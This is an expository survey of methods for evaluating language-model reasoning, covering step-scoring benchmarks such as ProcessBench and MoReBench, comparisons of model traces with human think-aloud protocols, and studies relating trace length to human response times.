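The best-known test of step scoring comes from Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, who collected 3,400 solutions that twelve open models had written to school, competition and Olympiad problems. A scorer must name the earliest wrong step or declare the solution correct. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions, a, and on correct ones, b:

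F1 = 2ab / (a + b).

A scorer that approves everything gets 0, and one with accuracies of 60% and 90% gets 72%.

Experts with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics supplied the labels. Among solutions with right answers, they found errors in 3.5% for school problems, 18.8% for the competition set, and 32.2% and 51.8% for the two Olympiad-level sets. The solutions came from 2024 models, so current rates may be much lower, but for every model, errors were more common on harder problems.

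The experts often disagreed, even with a reference solution. Zheng and colleagues added annotators until three agreed, and discarded the solution if five were not enough, which happened about 30% of the time. The first three experts agreed on only 47.8% of the flawed solutions kept from the hardest set. This is a rough human ceiling, and discarding solutions removes exactly those where the soundness of a step is debatable.

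In this test, the open process reward models of 2024 did worse than general language models prompted to criticise the solution, and worse than a scorer that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K. Automatic labelling remains a weak point. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports a very low F1 on ProcessBench for a scorer trained on pseudo-labels, and the best result for one trained with large-scale process supervision.

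Researchers disagree about how to score steps that follow an error. Zheng and colleagues ask only for the first error, because they regard the correctness of later steps as ambiguous when those steps may apply valid rules to a wrong number. A verifier prompt in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) instead treats such steps as invalid. In its example, a solver computes 15% of 80 as 120, and the next step, which only repeats 120 as the answer, also counts as fully invalid.

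A later benchmark, *PRMBench* (2025), has a model grade every step for redundancy as well as validity. *Hard2Verify* (2025) uses frontier models' answers to difficult, largely open-ended questions. It argues that PRMBench's errors, which a language model planted in correct solutions, may not resemble the mistakes that models make unprompted. *AudioProcessBench* (2026) extends the test to reasoning about sound, as earlier benchmarks had done for images.

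The most recent figures come from *LeanPRM* (2026), a benchmark of written proofs released with formal versions. GPT-5.6 Sol and three Claude models (Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1) labelled every step correctly in 71.7% to 80.3% of the proofs. This is a strict measure. If proofs had ten steps and mistakes were independent, a scorer that labelled about 97.5% of steps correctly would label only 78% of proofs perfectly. Still, the models mislabelled at least one step in about 20% to 28% of the proofs, which matters if a developer trains on the labels or a reader relies on them.

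A scorer that reliably tells right final answers from wrong ones still needs to be tested on whether it detects wrong steps. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, notes that these are different properties and recommends reporting both.

### Validity and redundancy

ReasonEval, the method that Xia and colleagues propose, uses the three PRM800K labels to separate two qualities. For each step, a scorer gives the probability of each label, and then

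validity = P(positive) + P(neutral),
redundancy = P(neutral).

The whole solution receives the lowest validity and the highest redundancy of any step. With invented probabilities, the solution for 16/64 might look like this:

| Step | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Validity | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restate the problem | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| 2. Cross out the 6s | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
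| 3. Write 1/4 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 4. Check and answer | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.07 |

Its validity is 0.07 and its redundancy 0.88, so it fails on both counts, because of different steps.

Xia and colleagues used ReasonEval to estimate the share of a model's right answers that rest on a wrong step. WizardMath-7B-V1.1 solved more competition problems than the older, much larger WizardMath-70B (31.0% against 18.7%), but the estimated share of flawed solutions among their right answers was almost the same (16.7% and 16.5%). For two other models, human checks found shares of 29.2% and 28.3%, close to ReasonEval's estimates of 29.8% and 31.3%. However, the researchers had used those checks to help set the threshold for calling a solution flawed, which partly explains the agreement.

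The redundancy score is much less reliable. The best scorer reached only 61.6 at recognising solutions with a redundant step, compared with 79.6 for invalid solutions. People may also find redundancy hard to define. The Abel models had high redundancy scores because their solutions often restated the problem first, a habit many teachers encourage.

### Comparison with a reference trace

Neither score compares the solution with one that people prefer. The Alignment Score, which Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought as a Lens*, developed at the University of Liverpool, is meant to do this. A second language model takes each pair of steps in a trace and estimates the probability that one entails the other (E), contradicts it (C) or is neutral towards it (N). The entropy of these probabilities measures how uncertain the relation is:

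H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over E, C and N.

The entropies of all pairs form a matrix. Dividing its entries above the diagonal by their total turns them into shares that add up to 1. The method does the same for a reference trace and compares the two sets of shares with the Jensen–Shannon divergence D, which is 0 when they are identical:

Alignment Score = 100 × (1 − D).

Suppose a reference solution for 16/64 divides the top and bottom by 16 in four steps, and the six pairs of steps have entropies of 0.4, 0.4, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. If the digit-crossing solution has entropies of 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, then D is about 0.025 (using base-2 logarithms) and the score is 97.5. A second solution, which is sound, halves both numbers four times, through 8/32, 4/16 and 2/8. Its entropies are 0.1, 0.4, 0.8, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2, and it scores only 83.6.

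| Measure | Crossing out the 6s | Halving four times |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 1 | 1 |
| Lowest step score, automatic labels | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Lowest validity, human labels | 0.07 | 0.96 |
| Highest redundancy | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| Alignment Score | 97.5 | 83.6 |

The numbers are invented, but the formula allows such a result. Entailments and contradictions both have an entropy of 0 when they are certain, so the matrix can't distinguish them. Doubling every entropy in a trace also leaves the score unchanged. For one-step traces, the formula appears to allow only a score of 100, because a single entry divided by itself is 1. The reported averages for such traces are between 75 and 82, so the actual calculation must include something the formula omits.

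The term "human-preferred" also needs qualification, because the researchers did not collect human preference labels. GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote more than 15,000 candidate references. The researchers removed those with wrong answers, had a language model select about 2,000 of the rest for readability and coherence, and then inspected that selection themselves, keeping 1,024. They describe this inspection as a sanity check. The score also partly measures imitation, because the tested models saw a worked example with a reference trace and had to solve the new problem in the same style and in exactly the same number of steps.

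### Reasoning under challenge

*Evaluating LLM Reasoning Beyond Correctness and CoT*, by Soheil Abbasloo of Microsoft Research, introduces a dialectical test called SIEV. A model answers a question, a second copy of the model argues against the answer, and the first copy then receives the objection and a prompt to update its answer. The second copy must object even if it would otherwise accept the answer. The test needs neither step labels nor a reference.

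The synthesis score is the accuracy of the updated answers. On school mathematics, o3 fell from 97.1% to 93.6% and GPT-5 from 96.8% to 82.0%, both much less than GPT-5-chat's drop of 40 points. All 21 models lost accuracy on average, on both benchmarks. A second measure rewards models whose two copies gave different answers:

dialectic score = synthesis score × (0.7 + 0.3 × share of questions with different answers).

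GPT-5-nano's copies disagreed on only 15.5% of the questions, which lowers its synthesis score from 84.4 to 63.0. GPT-5's copies disagreed on 81.4%, so its score drops less, from 82.0 to about 77. Abbasloo interprets rare disagreement as a sign that a model is replaying a pattern. But when about 96% of the first answers are right, a copy that disagrees is nearly always arguing for a wrong answer, and counting that as better reasoning seems odd.

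SIEV can show that two models with nearly equal accuracy differ greatly in how easily an objection sways them. But it still tests only outcomes, so a solver who crosses out the 6s, hears an objection and crosses them out again gets full marks. The result also depends on which model objects. GPT-5's synthesis score rose by 5.4 to 14 points when other models wrote the objections. Abbasloo concedes that the scores do not establish that a model's reasoning is authentic, that they ignore the quality of the objection, and that human judgement may be necessary to tell whether a synthesis shows insight. He claims only that they are a better basis for interpreting a model's reasoning than accuracy alone.

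### Grading moral reasoning

Moral dilemmas often have several defensible answers, so grading the conclusion makes little sense. For *MoReBench* (2025), 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. The dilemmas range from everyday questions of tact to decisions an AI system might face alone. Each criterion describes one thing a good response should do or avoid and has a weight from −3 to +3. A second expert reviewed each dilemma's list of criteria. A reasoning trace that meets every positive criterion and no negative one scores 100.

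For a dilemma about AI chess tutors, a good trace should include the point that relying on the tutor may stunt students' independent thinking and so hurt their tournament results. GPT-5-mini made this connection, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did not. Across 14 models, traces met 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 47.9% of those about weighing considerations against each other logically.

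The researchers also tested whether the lists of criteria favour one conclusion. For 30 dilemmas, two groups of experts wrote high-quality reasoning for opposite choices. Their average scores were 0.53 and 0.55 out of a maximum of 1, and the difference was not significant. This result is direct evidence that the criteria grade the reasoning procedure rather than the conclusion, and no other measure in this section has such evidence. The scores also give a human reference point, since even philosophers who set out to write excellent reasoning in about 500 words earned little more than half of the maximum.

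Comparisons between models are less reliable. For proprietary models, the "traces" are usually summaries generated by another process, so a low score may reflect a terse summary. Longer traces also have more chances to meet a criterion, and smaller models, which tend to write more, often beat larger ones. Correcting the score for length partly reverses this. The grader was also a language model, whose F1 against human graders was about 76% in its worst category. The human graders agreed with each other well but not perfectly.

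### Valid steps that no person would take

A solver could simplify 16/64 by multiplying both numbers by 7 and then dividing 112 and 448 by 112. Hardly anyone would do this, but each step is valid, so a process reward model trained on correctness has no basis for penalizing it. ReasonEval might mark the detour as redundant, but it would mark a pupil's restatement of the problem the same way. Crossing out the 6s is invalid, yet a real pupil might do it, so a low validity score doesn't show whether an error is human. These scorers therefore serve the checkable target and, where the standard is mathematical correctness, the normative one, but they don't address the descriptive target.

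Xia and colleagues would probably accept this, since their stated aim is accurate and efficient reasoning. They also argue against the obvious remedy of comparing the solution with a reference, because many paths lead to the same answer, so any single one is an unreliable standard. Wang and colleagues in Liverpool acknowledge that their score may favour some styles of reasoning over equally valid ones, and present it as a diagnostic indicator that guarantees neither truth nor safety. Several references per problem, written by people who solve it in different ways, would reduce this risk. The MoReBench criteria avoid it by listing what good reasoning should contain without fixing its order or conclusion.

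### Overlap with accuracy

The main evidence for the Alignment Score is that it tracks accuracy. Across eight models, a model's average Alignment Score has a correlation of 0.88 with its accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, and correlates almost as strongly with its results on two other benchmarks. With only eight models, the 95% confidence interval for the MATH correlation is wide, from about 0.46 to 0.98. The score also varies little between models. Falcon-7B, which solves 1% of MATH, averages 76.0, and DeepSeek-R1, which solves 97%, averages 84.0.

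A measure of process that correlated perfectly with accuracy would rank models in the same order, so it would add nothing to the ranking. The Liverpool researchers reply that they compute the score without looking at the model's answer, so its agreement with accuracy supports it as a signal of reasoning quality. They also used Alignment Score to choose among several sampled traces, which raised accuracy by an average of 0.57 percentage points over majority voting. In a variant, they kept the majority answer and picked the highest-scoring trace that led to it. Language-model judges found those traces more readable in 45.5% of comparisons and less readable in 22.5%. This is some evidence that the score is useful beyond tracking accuracy, but the judges' prompt named the method behind each trace, which could have influenced them.

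A more demanding test would compare equally accurate traces or models to see whether the process measure predicts anything else, such as success on altered problems or the errors a human reader finds. ReasonEval's results for two WizardMath models are a step in that direction, since the measure and accuracy diverged. MoReBench's scores diverge most from other measures, with correlations between −0.25 and 0.22 across four measures covering user preference, general reasoning, mathematics and coding. These low correlations could mean that moral reasoning is a separate skill, but trace length, summarised traces and grading errors would also weaken them.

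## Comparisons with people thinking aloud

A step scorer can show that a solution is sound, but finding out whether people would reach it the same way requires a record of people solving problems. Psychologists have long used think-aloud protocols to get one, transcribing what people say as they solve a problem and analysing it step by step.

### Newell and Simon's comparison

Researchers first compared transcripts of people thinking aloud with a program's steps around 1960. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon had written the General Problem Solver (GPS), a program that compares the current state of a problem with the goal, picks a difference and looks for an operation that reduces differences of that kind. If the program can't apply the operation yet, making it applicable becomes a new goal. Newell and Simon called this means-ends analysis. People do the same thing when they need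 to get to the airport, find that the car won't start and phone a mechanic.

Newell and Simon gave a student a set of rules for rewriting logical formulas and asked him to talk while he turned

(R ⊃ ~P) · (~R ⊃ Q) into ~(~Q · P).

The student first considered a rule that drops one half of the formula, then rejected it because the goal contained letters from both halves. GPS tried the same rule and rejected it for much the same reason. But at one point the student changed both halves together, while GPS changed them one at a time. Newell and Simon treated both the matches and the mismatches as evidence about whether GPS was a good theory of the student's thinking, which makes their comparison a test of strong equivalence in Pylyshyn's sense.

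The log that GPS printed was an exact record of its operations, so only the student's report was in doubt. A language model's reasoning trace may also be unfaithful, which makes comparing it with a person's think-aloud protocol less reliable.

### When spoken thought is good evidence

*Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) sets out when a think-aloud protocol can be trusted. It proposes that people can report only what they are currently attending to, so participants should speak during the task, while the thoughts are still in short-term memory, and should say what is passing through their minds without explaining it. Thoughts that are already in words take little effort to say. Putting images into words slows people down but shouldn't change the order of their thoughts. Asking for explanations makes people do extra thinking and can change how they solve the problem. Even a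 good protocol has gaps, because people sometimes have no steps to report. An adult who sees 3 + 4, for example, simply knows that it makes 7.

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published the best-known case against verbal reports, *Telling More Than We Can Know*, in 1977. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right about four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly everyone denied it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no access to the causes of their judgements and, when asked for a reason, give one that seems plausible, as an onlooker would.

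Ericsson and Simon replied that these participants had to explain a choice after making it, which breaks two of their conditions. The shoppers may also never have attended to position, in which case Ericsson and Simon's theory predicts that they couldn't report it. The reply is convincing, but it means that a protocol is evidence only of what a person attended to and in what order, so even a perfect protocol would miss a bias like the shoppers'. The reply also doesn't resolve the earlier doubt about annotators' reasons, since annotators explain a choice after making it.

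### Twenty-eight elements of reasoning

The largest comparison of protocols with model traces is *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning* by Li and colleagues. They drew on decades of cognitive science to list 28 elements of reasoning in four groups:

| Group | What it covers | Elements |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning invariants | Properties that should hold throughout | Logical coherence, compositionality, productivity, conceptual processing |
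| Meta-cognitive controls | Choosing and monitoring one's own reasoning | Self-awareness, context awareness, strategy selection, goal management, evaluation |
| Reasoning representations | Ways of organising knowledge and steps | Sequential, hierarchical, network, ordinal, causal, temporal and spatial organisation |
| Reasoning operations | Actions that build, check or change a representation | Context alignment, knowledge alignment, verification, selective attention, adaptive detail management, decomposition and integration, representational restructuring, pattern recognition, abstraction, forward chaining, backward chaining, backtracking |

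Compositionality means building complex ideas from simpler ones, and productivity means generating many new thoughts from a limited stock. Forward chaining means reasoning from known facts towards the goal, while backward chaining starts at the goal and works back to what it requires.

GPT-4.1 coded the traces. For each element, it marked the passages that showed that element and scored the trace 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (present). Passages could overlap, so one sentence could count towards several elements. The researchers developed GPT-4.1's instructions over several rounds, using transcripts that two people had coded by hand.

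The study covers about 192,000 traces from 18 models. About 170,000 come from 16 open text models that worked on the same 10,612 problems, and about 5,000 come from one audio model. The remaining 18,000 are a published set of traces about images. The study counts this set as one model, although some of the traces began as human-written templates or as material from the web that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then polished. The text results therefore best describe how models reason.

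The November 2025 version of the study had 54 transcripts from 18 people, who could search the web and take notes. The latest version treats those transcripts as a pilot. For the main comparison, the researchers wrote 30 new problems that need no special expertise: ten story problems (calculations set in a short narrative), ten that ask for a diagnosis and a remedy, and ten case analyses. They recruited 240 people online, and each person thought aloud on between 1 and 13 problems. After excluding transcripts with no attempt at reasoning, they had 1,346 transcripts from 236 people. Fifteen text models solved the same problems.

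### What survived the larger sample

A larger sample reversed the most quoted finding of the first version, which was that people reason more abstractly while models list and repeat surface details. Human coders had compared 30 traces from each group and found abstraction in 54% of the human traces and 36% of the models'. One example was a puzzle that asks whether dominoes can cover a chessboard with two opposite corners removed. They can't, because the missing squares have the same colour and every domino covers one square of each colour. One participant gave this argument in 166 tokens, while DeepSeek-R1 wrote 7,632, mostly counting and recounting squares. In the larger sample, models scored higher on both abstraction and conceptual processing. On the case analyses, for instance, conceptual processing was clearly present in 37% of model traces and 17% of human ones.

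Sample size is only one possible reason for the reversal, since the problems, the participants and the coder also changed. The chessboard example was also weak evidence, because the puzzle is famous and the participant may have known the answer.

| Finding in November 2025 | Result with 1,346 human traces |
|---|---|
| People use more abstraction and conceptual processing | Reversed |
| People show more self-awareness | Still true |
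| Models rely more on sequential organisation | Still true (on case analyses, present in 81% of model traces and 25% of human ones) |
| Models narrow their range of elements on ill-structured problems, where success needs a wider range | Partly true, but people narrow theirs more |

The last row compares well-structured problems, which have a clear goal and a known procedure, with ill-structured ones, which have neither. The first version described models as falling back on rigid step-by-step reasoning when a problem became vague. In the matched data, people used 41% fewer elements on ill-structured problems, and models used 26% fewer. Both groups also did less forward chaining and less sequential organisation on case analyses than on story problems.

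Models monitored their reasoning less in case analyses than in story problems, while people changed little. The average verification score fell by 0.76 in models and 0.16 in people, on a scale from 0 to 2 after a correction for length. Scores for evaluating overall progress fell by 0.72 in models and 0.08 in people. Goal management fell by 0.38 in models and rose slightly in people. Li and colleagues suggest that models check their work where an answer can be recomputed because they learnt to do so from rewards for verifiable answers. This is plausible, but the study didn't test it by varying the training.

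For both people and models, however, correct answers were associated with more forward chaining, compositionality, selective attention and decomposition. This is arguably the study's best evidence for some process-level alignment, although Li and colleagues point out that any solver may need these elements to solve the problems.

Failure is easier to see in people's transcripts than in model traces. Logical coherence scored 77% higher in correct human traces than in incorrect ones, and the gap in models was less than a quarter as large. Meta-cognitive controls made up 25% of the coded reasoning in people's incorrect traces and 17% in their correct ones. In models, failure showed up as less verification, which made up a 71% smaller share of the reasoning in incorrect traces than in correct ones.

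One of the study's statistics is easy to misread. To find which elements go with success, the researchers used pointwise mutual information, setting negative values to zero:

association = log [P(element present | right answer) / P(element present)].

In the first version, logical coherence appeared in 91% of model traces but had an average association of only 0.091. This low score mostly reflects how common coherence is. The association is the logarithm of a ratio whose numerator is a probability and can't exceed 1, so an element present in 91% of traces can't score above log(1/0.91), which is about 0.09 with natural logarithms and 0.14 in base 2. Spatial organisation could score 0.252 only because it was rare, at 9.8% of traces. The researchers instead took the low score for coherence as a sign that models attempt coherence without achieving it, and annotators who inspected the traces agreed.

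Li and colleagues also tested whether models improve when told to follow the patterns found in successful traces. Those patterns usually begin with selective attention (picking out the facts that matter), while typical traces go straight to forward chaining. The first version of the paper reported gains of up to 66.7%, a relative improvement by a 7-billion-parameter model on diagnosis problems. In the latest version, which uses new instructions and a new grader, the same model loses 4 percentage points on them. The stronger models still gain 5.3 points on average and 18.8 on dilemmas, while the weakest lose 3.6. Following successful patterns therefore seems to help models that are already capable, though by much less than the first version reported.

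### Models that play the part of a student

Li and colleagues let the models reason in their default way, but tutoring software needs a model that can anticipate how a learner will think. Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026), in *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, tested this ability with 630 utterances from ten university students who talked while solving chemistry problems in a tutoring program. They told GPT-4.1 to act as a novice and produce the student's next utterance. In the simple condition, the model received only what the student had just said. In the extended condition, it also received the problem, the student's earlier entries, the part of the screen in use and the tutor's feedback.

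To compare the model's utterance with the student's, the researchers turned each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and took the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

Utterances with the same meaning score close to 1 and unrelated ones close to 0. The averages were low, at 0.16 with the simple context and 0.19 with the extended one, but the study doesn't report how high two students would score when compared with each other. They might not score much above 0.19 either, because students at the same step might say different things. After saying "Two atoms", one student might ask for a hint, while another might mutter a number or complain.

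The other measures are more informative because the model can do well on them without reproducing the student's exact words. The model's utterances were much longer than the students', with longer sentences and slightly less varied vocabulary. The researchers also measured coherence by how similar each utterance was to the context before it. The model scored higher than the students, by 0.22 in the simple condition and 0.44 in the extended one. After "Two atoms", the model wrote that it would lay everything out step by step and then solved the whole problem. Giving the model more information made its utterances slightly more similar to the students' but doubled the gap in coherence.

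Coherence here means closeness in topic to the preceding text, so a model can raise its score by repeating the problem. Li and colleagues' coders looked for consistency between steps instead, though their finding points in the same direction.

Borchers and colleagues also describe the models as overconfident in predicting students' success. Before each step, GPT-4.1 estimated the probability that the student would get it right. Its estimates averaged 69% with the simple context and 83% with the extended one, while the students succeeded about 36% of the time. The estimates also barely distinguished the steps students got right from those they got wrong. In a random pair of one successful and one unsuccessful step, the successful step had the higher estimate 53% of the time with the simple context and 57% with the extended one, compared with 50% for guessing.

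The size of the bias depended on how the researchers asked for predictions. When GPT-4.1 had to answer yes or no, it predicted success for 42% of steps with the simple context, only six percentage points too many. A smaller open model, WizardLM-2-7B, was also too optimistic in every condition, but extra context reduced its bias when it had to answer yes or no. The evidence that models are too optimistic therefore seems stronger than the evidence that context makes them more so.

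Borchers and colleagues attribute the results to training text that contains polished expert solutions and few false starts, and to models' lack of a human working memory. They tested neither explanation, and checking the first would require counting reasoning behaviours in the training data. They also deliberately kept the prompt short and did not describe how novices talk, so the study shows what models do by default when told to act like a student. A model trained on real think-aloud protocols might do better.

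### Coding a trace by episodes and by levels of thinking

Researchers have also borrowed coding schemes from education. The mathematician Alan Schoenfeld developed one from videotapes of students and mathematicians thinking aloud. He divided their work into episodes of reading, analysing, planning, implementing, exploring and verifying, and later added monitoring, which covers remarks about how the work is going. He found that the best solvers stood out for how they managed their knowledge as well as for how much they had. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) adds an episode for stating the answer and applies the scheme to every sentence that 15 models wrote on 100 mathematics problems.

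Bloom's taxonomy was designed to classify educational goals. Its revised version has six levels: remembering, understanding, applying, analysing, evaluating and creating. Zoumpoulidi, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos (2026), in *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (LRMs are large reasoning models), used its levels to label the traces of seven models on school and competition problems. Unlike Schoenfeld's codes, which record the stage the solver has reached, Bloom's levels record the kind of thinking a step requires.

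The invented trace below answers the question "A rectangle has a perimeter of 20 and an area of 24. How long is its longer side?" The last column gives one plausible element from Li and colleagues' list.

| Line | Schoenfeld | Bloom | Element |
|---|---|---|---|
| The perimeter is 20 and the area is 24. | Read | Remember | Selective attention |
| A perimeter is twice the sum of the two sides. | Analyse | Remember | Knowledge alignment |
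| So the sides add up to 10 and multiply to 24. | Analyse | Understand | Forward chaining |
| I'll list pairs that add up to 10 and check their products. | Plan | Analyse | Strategy selection |
| Maybe both sides are whole numbers. | Explore | Analyse | Productivity |
| 7 and 3 give 21. | Implement | Apply | Forward chaining |
| I'm not sure this is getting anywhere. | Monitor | Evaluate | Evaluation |
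| 6 and 4 give 24. | Implement | Apply | Forward chaining |
| Twice 6 + 4 is 20, so that fits. | Verify | Evaluate | Verification |
| The longer side is 6. | Answer | Understand | Sequential organisation |

Bloom's taxonomy groups the first two lines together because both involve recall, whereas Schoenfeld's scheme separates reading the problem from bringing in a relevant fact. Other lines require judgement. A coder could reasonably label the fourth and fifth lines "create", because Bloom's definition of creating includes planning and generating ideas. Yet in Zoumpoulidi and colleagues' results, creating makes up less than 1% of each model's steps. In the Schoenfeld coding, planning and exploring together make up about 15% of DeepSeek-R1's text. The problems differ, but the Bloom coder probably put most planning into other levels.

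The clearest result from the Schoenfeld coding comes from a model that can run with or without a long trace:

| Qwen3-32B | Implement | Analyse | Explore | Verify | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a reasoning trace | 36.9% | 25.6% | 11.6% | 10.5% | 12,931 tokens |
| Without one | 65.8% | 13.0% | 1.0% | 3.4% | 2,649 tokens |

The extra text is therefore more than a longer version of the same calculation. Li, Fan and colleagues also found that models more often moved from exploring to monitoring or renewed analysis in correct solutions, and tended to continue the calculation or stop in incorrect ones. Schoenfeld observed a similar pattern in good human solvers. But Li, Fan and colleagues coded no human protocols, so they did not test how closely a model's profile matches that of people, even though their categories were derived from people.

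Both studies find that reading and recall come first in the traces, calculation dominates the middle, and checking increases towards the end. This order is weak evidence of human-like reasoning, since any solver has to take in a problem before calculating and get a result before checking it.

The profiles also differ between the two coding schemes. In the Schoenfeld coding, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, closely resembles its teacher: implementing accounts for 36.5% of its reasoning and 36.4% of the teacher's. In the Bloom coding, applying accounts for 43.9% of its steps but 32.9% of the teacher's. Phi-4-Reasoning has a typical profile in the Schoenfeld coding but is an outlier in the Bloom coding, where it spends 28% of its steps on remembering, more than twice the share of any other model. The two studies used different problems and units of text, so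 it is unclear whether the schemes or the materials caused the disagreement.

### Other differences between the two records

People speak their protocols, while models write their traces. Speaking takes effort, so people leave out what seems obvious. In the chessboard example, the annotators noted that the participant voiced no check of his or her answer, which doesn't mean that no check took place. The model traces in Li and colleagues' matched comparison were also longer, with a median of 475 words against 326, and longer traces contain more elements. The researchers therefore corrected each score for the number of words w in the trace:

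corrected score = score × log 368 / log w,

where 368 is the median length of all the traces. A score of 2 becomes 1.78 in a trace of 750 words and 2.36 in one of 150. This removes the average effect of length but can't recover thoughts that people never voiced.

The comparison also depends on the participants' expertise. Borchers and colleagues note that experts' protocols are more coherent and goal-directed than novices', so a model that seems too coherent compared with ten chemistry students might seem normal compared with ten chemists. This doesn't matter for a tutoring program that needs to simulate students, because the model still failed to do that. But a study of whether models reason like people in general would need protocols from experts too. Li and colleagues' study doesn't provide them, because its participants were members of the public solving problems that need no expertise.

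Groups that differ in accuracy will also differ in their average profile, even if they reason alike. People got only 38% of the matched problems right. With the shares given earlier, meta-cognitive controls should take up an average of

0.38 × 17% + 0.62 × 25% ≈ 22%

of their reasoning. If the same people had got 80% right, the average would be 18.6%, although nothing about how they succeed or fail had changed. Comparing correct traces with correct ones and incorrect with incorrect, as Li and colleagues do for some of their results, avoids this. The first version's 30-trace comparison reported only overall rates.

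All three large coding studies used a language model as the coder. In the Schoenfeld study, GPT-5 agreed with people on 86% of the sentences, for a kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. In the Bloom study, Llama-3.3-70B's agreement with each of two people was about 0.91, and their agreement with each other was 0.89. But both checks used text written by models, and a coder that handles tidy prose well may do worse with automatic transcripts of hesitant speech. On case analyses, GPT-4.1 found logical coherence in 99% of model traces and 54% of human ones, and some of that gap could come from broken sentences and transcription errors. Human coders could measure how much by coding cleaned-up transcripts without knowing which came from people.

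Finally, the traces come almost entirely from open models. Li and colleagues left out closed models because these show only summaries of their reasoning. The Schoenfeld study included some closed models but could code only their final answers. In that study, OpenAI's o3-mini has 1% exploring and 4.7% verifying, close to the profile of a model that doesn't reason at length. These figures describe how o3-mini presents a solution, not how much it explored and checked beforehand.

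## Comparisons of effort: reasoning length and human response times

Developers of closed models often hide the text of a reasoning trace but report how many tokens it contains, so researchers can still compare its length with the time people spend on the same problem.

The comparison relies on relative difficulty, one of Dawson's three sources of evidence about procedures. If two solvers use similar steps, the problems that take one longer should also take the other longer. The reverse inference is weaker because different methods can be slow on the same problems.

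Reasoning length and human response time are both rough measures of effort. A model does a similar amount of computation for each token, so the length of a trace indicates total computation, but some of the text may contribute nothing to the answer. Davidson (2026), in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, points out that human response times include reading, attention and pressing a key as well as deliberation.

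### The cost-of-thinking study

In November 2025, Andrea de Varda and colleagues published *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* in the journal PNAS. They compared the length of DeepSeek-R1's traces with human response times on seven tasks: arithmetic in digits, arithmetic in words, syllogisms, formal logic, relational reasoning, intuitive judgements about causes, and abstract puzzles. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, later reused all of these except the puzzles, and they list the following sizes for their versions:

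| Task | Problems | People |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (digits and words) | 168 | 60 |
| Syllogisms | 32 | 24 |
| Formal logic | 20 | 84 |
| Relational reasoning | 84 | 310 |
| Intuitive judgements | 144 | 58 |

De Varda and colleagues correlated the length of a model's reasoning traces with human response times in two ways. Within each task, they compared the trace length for each problem with the average response time, and the correlations ranged from 0.34 to 0.89, with a mean of 0.57. Across tasks, they compared each task's average trace length with its average response time, and the correlation was 0.97. Five other open models showed the same pattern.

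A correlation of 0.57 means that trace length accounts for about a third of the variation in response time among problems of the same kind. The cross-task correlation is much higher, but it is based on only seven points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to nearly 1. MIT News described the finding as a match in the kinds of problems that need the most processing, which is a fair account of the cross-task result. But the cross-task comparison is an easier test, because almost any solver would need more work for an abstract puzzle than for a short sum. The within-task correlations are more informative because they compare problems with similar formats.

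### Three objections and the replies

Critics soon challenged what the correlations meant, and de Varda and colleagues replied. Hu and Wang summarise the exchange.

Dujmović argued that two systems can behave similarly without sharing a mechanism, just as a bird and a car both take longer over a longer journey, though one flaps its wings and the other burns petrol. De Varda and colleagues replied that they were describing a correspondence at the rational level, meaning how a solver adapts to the demands of a task, not at the algorithmic level. As Davidson explains, systems that differ internally can still distribute their effort alike if each adapts to the structure of the task. This is a reasonable defence of the finding, but on this reading the correlations are not evidence of strong equivalence in Pylyshyn's sense.

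Y. Hu objected that a trace might not be faithful, because it could help the model produce its next words without describing the underlying computation. De Varda and colleagues answered that a trace, like a person's verbal report, need not be a transparent record of the computation. Its length could still track difficulty, and that correlation would need an explanation even if every sentence in the trace were misleading. A student, for example, might cross out more on harder exam questions without those marks revealing how the student solved them.

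Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, supported their objection with an experiment. They reasoned that if the tokens reflect human-like thinking, changing the number of tokens should change the model's performance. They had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, solve six of the tasks with traces of different lengths or with no trace. Accuracy hardly changed on five. On 12 simple sums, the model also wrote about as many tokens for single-digit numbers as for two-digit ones, although people took longer over the two-digit sums.

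The finding that longer traces didn't help is weak evidence, since a person who can already do a sum gains nothing from extra time either. The result with no trace matters more, because if a model does about as well without writing anything, the length of its usual trace can't measure how much written reasoning the problem requires. It may only measure how much the model has learnt to write about such problems. De Varda and colleagues replied that the simplest sums are near a floor, and that token counts do rise with complexity.

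Vankov and colleagues suggest that models write longer traces for harder problems because their training data contains longer demonstrations for those problems. A model could then copy the pattern without needing more computation for harder problems. Davidson objects that this covers only part of the training, because developers of models such as DeepSeek-R1 also use outcome rewards, which can change the length of traces without giving the model an example to copy.

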